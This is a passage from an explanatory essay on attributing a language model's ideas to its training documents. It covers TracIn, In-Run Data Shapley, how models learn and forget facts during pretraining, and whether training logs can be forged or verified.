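Real training probably falls somewhere in between, since documents a model already predicts well change it less. Version B illustrates how uneven the credit could be. If each document gets credit for what it adds when it arrives, the first gets about 22,000 times as much as the last, and the first 100 together get 63% of the total.

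### Crediting documents step by step

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method of this kind called TracIn. Let x be a text that expresses the idea, θₜ the parameters before step t, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If the model trains on document z at step t, its loss on x falls by approximately

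ℓ(x, θₜ) − ℓ(x, θₜ₊₁) ≈ η · ∇ℓ(x, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

The document gains credit if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of x, and loses credit if the two point in opposite directions. Its score is the sum of these credits over all the steps that used it. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that earlier methods define influence by changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the set fixed and follows the model through training. In the ideal version, each step uses one document and the credits are the actual changes in loss, so they add up to the total change over the run.

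Real training uses batches, and calculating a separate gradient for every document at every step takes a lot of computation. The practical version of TracIn therefore calculates gradients for the whole training set at only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, as if the model trained on every document once between checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. This version of TracIn also discards the order of the documents, which a defender of preemption needs.

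Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, keep the order. At each step, their method starts from the model's actual parameters and considers how the loss on x would have changed if only some of the documents in the batch had contributed to the update. It calculates each document's Shapley value for that step, then adds up the values over the run. A simple approximation gives the same formula as ideal TracIn. A more accurate one subtracts a term for overlap within the batch:

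credit of z at step t ≈ η · ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z) − (η²/2) · ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ · Hₓ · Σⱼ ∇ℓ(zⱼ)

Here Hₓ is the Hessian of the loss on x, and the sum runs over all documents in the batch. If the batch contains many copies of z, the subtracted term is large, so the copies share the credit.

Copies in different batches do not share credit in this way, because the earlier copy changes the parameters and the later one gets credit only for what it adds. If the 1,000 documents in version A were scattered at random among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's final training mix, and each batch held 2,048 documents, the expected number of pairs in the same batch would be about 0.26. For redundant ideas, the method would therefore assign credit almost entirely by the order in which the copies appeared.

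The main advantage of In-Run Data Shapley is that it concerns one particular model, whereas a Shapley value based on retraining is the same for every model that a training procedure might produce. The simpler version also takes barely longer than ordinary training. But researchers must either choose x before training starts or approximate the scores later from checkpoints. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also criticises the need to choose x in advance. According to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), the original method does not extend directly to Adam, a popular alternative to the simple optimiser it assumes.

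### A test with reworded text

To test whether a document can get credit for text that does not copy it, Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model. They had GPT-4 write new texts that resembled a training passage to varying degrees, then calculated where that passage ranked among about 320,000 training passages as a contributor to each new text. The table gives average ranks, with 1 as the highest.

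| Relation of the new text to the original | In-Run Data Shapley (more accurate version) | Influence function | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic only | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In one example, the original is a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, and the new text is a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that training text can contribute substantially to output that does not resemble it, and that its owners should receive compensation.

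The evidence for this is weaker than the ranks suggest. A rank of 142 is in the top 0.05%, but the passage may still have received very little credit. The violinist story also shares a topic with the original but doesn't state the same idea. The heavy paraphrases are closer to an idea restated in new words, and for those, keyword search ranked the original highest.

A high score also does not mean that the model needed the document. The method measures the effect a document had when the model trained on it, and if the developers had left it out, later documents might have had the same effect. In version A, a measure based on the model's answers gives the fiftieth document all the credit, because the answers change only at that point. A measure based on loss would probably also credit the 49 before it, since they would have gradually made the idea more probable.

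### When a document arrives

The first document to state an idea is not necessarily the first one a model learns it from. Earlier documents have the advantage when learning only requires filling a gap, but a model that has not yet learned what a gene is may learn little from a research paper on resistance genes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how data that helped to form an ability can become redundant, while other data becomes useful only once the model has learned the prerequisites.

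*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives a similar prediction from a mathematical theory of learning, in which a document's influence rises and falls during training and peaks as the model moves between stages of learning. Wang, Mittal and colleagues observed such changes when they tracked contributions to a mathematical text over the first 10,000 steps. General web pages helped at first, probably by teaching basic language, but their contribution soon became negative and then approached zero. Scientific papers contributed far more than their share of the data.

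Researchers can account for timing without recording every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) divides a run into segments and estimates the average effect of removing a document from one of them. This method needs only a handful of checkpoints and can distinguish a document used early from one used late, but it can't distinguish documents within the same segment by timing.

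Finding the right moment in a run is also easier than finding the right document. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own generated answers. The methods identified the relevant steps with 4.1 to 4.9 times the precision of chance, but so did a control that considered only the size of the gradient and ignored the behaviour, which means the methods had found the steps at which the model was learning rather than the answers that carried the behaviour.

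### Learning and forgetting facts

Preemption also requires that the model keep what it learned from the early documents. Chang, Park and colleagues tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), using partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued the training and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models trained on a passage once, on ten exact copies or on ten rewordings, with 100 steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases in sentences that repeated the passage, reworded it or combined several of its facts.

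The probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell, so the models learned facts through many small gains that partly faded between exposures. The first exposure produced the largest gain. Forgetting slowed over time, with the models losing about the same share of their original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled.

Exact copies produced larger gains than rewordings, but the models generally forgot the copies somewhat faster, and both ended at a similar level after 2,000 steps. On reworded test sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model's forgetting rate early in training was 0.24 for copies and 0.20 for rewordings. At the latest stage tested, it was 0.21 for both.

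Chang, Park and colleagues infer that there is a limit to how far apart exposures to a fact can be for a model to learn it. Beyond that limit, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training continues. They did not observe this limit directly, and they expect it to vary between facts. Smaller batches shortened the estimated limit considerably.

Forgetting can reverse the answer in version A. Suppose the 1,000 documents are evenly spaced through the run and the model retains only what it learned in the last 5% of it. Only the last 50 documents would then count, and removing any one of them would leave the final model without the idea. Those 50 would be the source, each with a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the first 50 would be irrelevant. If the model instead retained what it learned in the last 10%, 100 documents would count and no single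 one would be necessary.

Real forgetting has no such sharp cutoff, so early documents probably keep part of their effect. The model gains a lot from its first exposures to an idea, which gives early documents more influence, but forgetting shifts influence towards later ones. The balance depends on how often the idea comes up. The experiment followed at most ten exposures, so it does not show what happens over thousands.

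Forgetting also complicates step-by-step credit. A document keeps its credit for a gain that the model later loses, and the loss counts against whichever documents the model was training on at the time. For example, a cake recipe could receive negative credit for an idea about antibiotics if the model partly forgot the idea while training on the recipe.

### Different data, same parameters

All of this assumes that the records of the run are genuine. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log that developers could use to prove they had trained a model. The log contains checkpoints, the data used at each step and the training settings, so a verifier can repeat the steps and compare the results.

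Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that such a log cannot prove that a document was absent from training. A dishonest developer can keep the checkpoints and rewrite the log, replacing each batch that contains the unwanted document with a different batch that would have produced almost the same update.

This is possible because each update uses the average gradient of a batch. Let σ² be the total variance of the update that a single random example produces. Averaging over b examples divides the variance by b, so the probability that a batch's update differs from the expected one by ε or more is at most

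σ² / (b · ε²)

If two batches each produce an update within ε of the expected update, their updates are within 2ε of each other. With large enough batches, almost any batch can therefore substitute for another. In a test on handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues searched random batches for the best substitute and reproduced the recorded parameters to within 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁶ with large batches.

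Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) reply in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that producing almost the same update is not enough. They give conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same update. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions, including some that the earlier method would classify as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models.

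Exact checking is not always possible, though. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) confirmed that honest recomputation can match perfectly on the original hardware, but found that different hardware introduced small errors. They therefore compared the errors from forgeries with these hardware errors instead of requiring an exact match. At the two higher levels of numerical precision they tested, replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as those from honest recomputation. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect, and at the lowest precision the error was sometimes no larger than one from honest recomputation.

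Forgeries worked best on examples the model already predicted well, because these had small gradients. The documents easiest to erase from a log are therefore those the model was learning least from at that step. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) adds that data points with closely matching gradients are extremely rare under ordinary conditions, so a forger would need unusual data that an auditor might notice.

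Exact copies are an exception because they have identical gradients. *zkUnlearner* (2025) found that forgery is highly effective with exact copies, even if publicly verifiable randomness determines the batches. Exact checking would therefore expose a developer who replaced one rewording with another that has a different gradient, but not one who replaced one website's copy of a news article with another website's identical copy.

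Even a perfectly forged training log would not show that the idea has no source. Either a stove or a radiator could have heated a room to 20°C, but there is still a fact about which one did. Thudi and colleagues' argument limits what the parameters and the log can prove about a model's history. It leaves open whether that history singles out a source.

### What a complete log would settle

With a log of every training step, investigators could establish which documents the model trained on, in what order, and when it first expressed the idea. They could check whether later documents still strengthened the idea, and so whether the case was closer to preemption or overdetermination. To test a document's effect on this particular model, they could also restart training from just before that document and leave it out, keeping everything else the same.

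The log would not determine whether to credit the documents that first taught the model the idea or those that later kept the model from forgetting it. It also would not show whether the people who wrote the first 50 documents had copied the idea from someone whose text came later in the shuffle.

Even the restarted run would be hard to interpret. Small numerical differences grow during training, so omitting a cake recipe might also change a borderline answer about antibiotics. Averaging over many runs would filter out these chance effects, but the result would no longer describe the one model whose training was logged.
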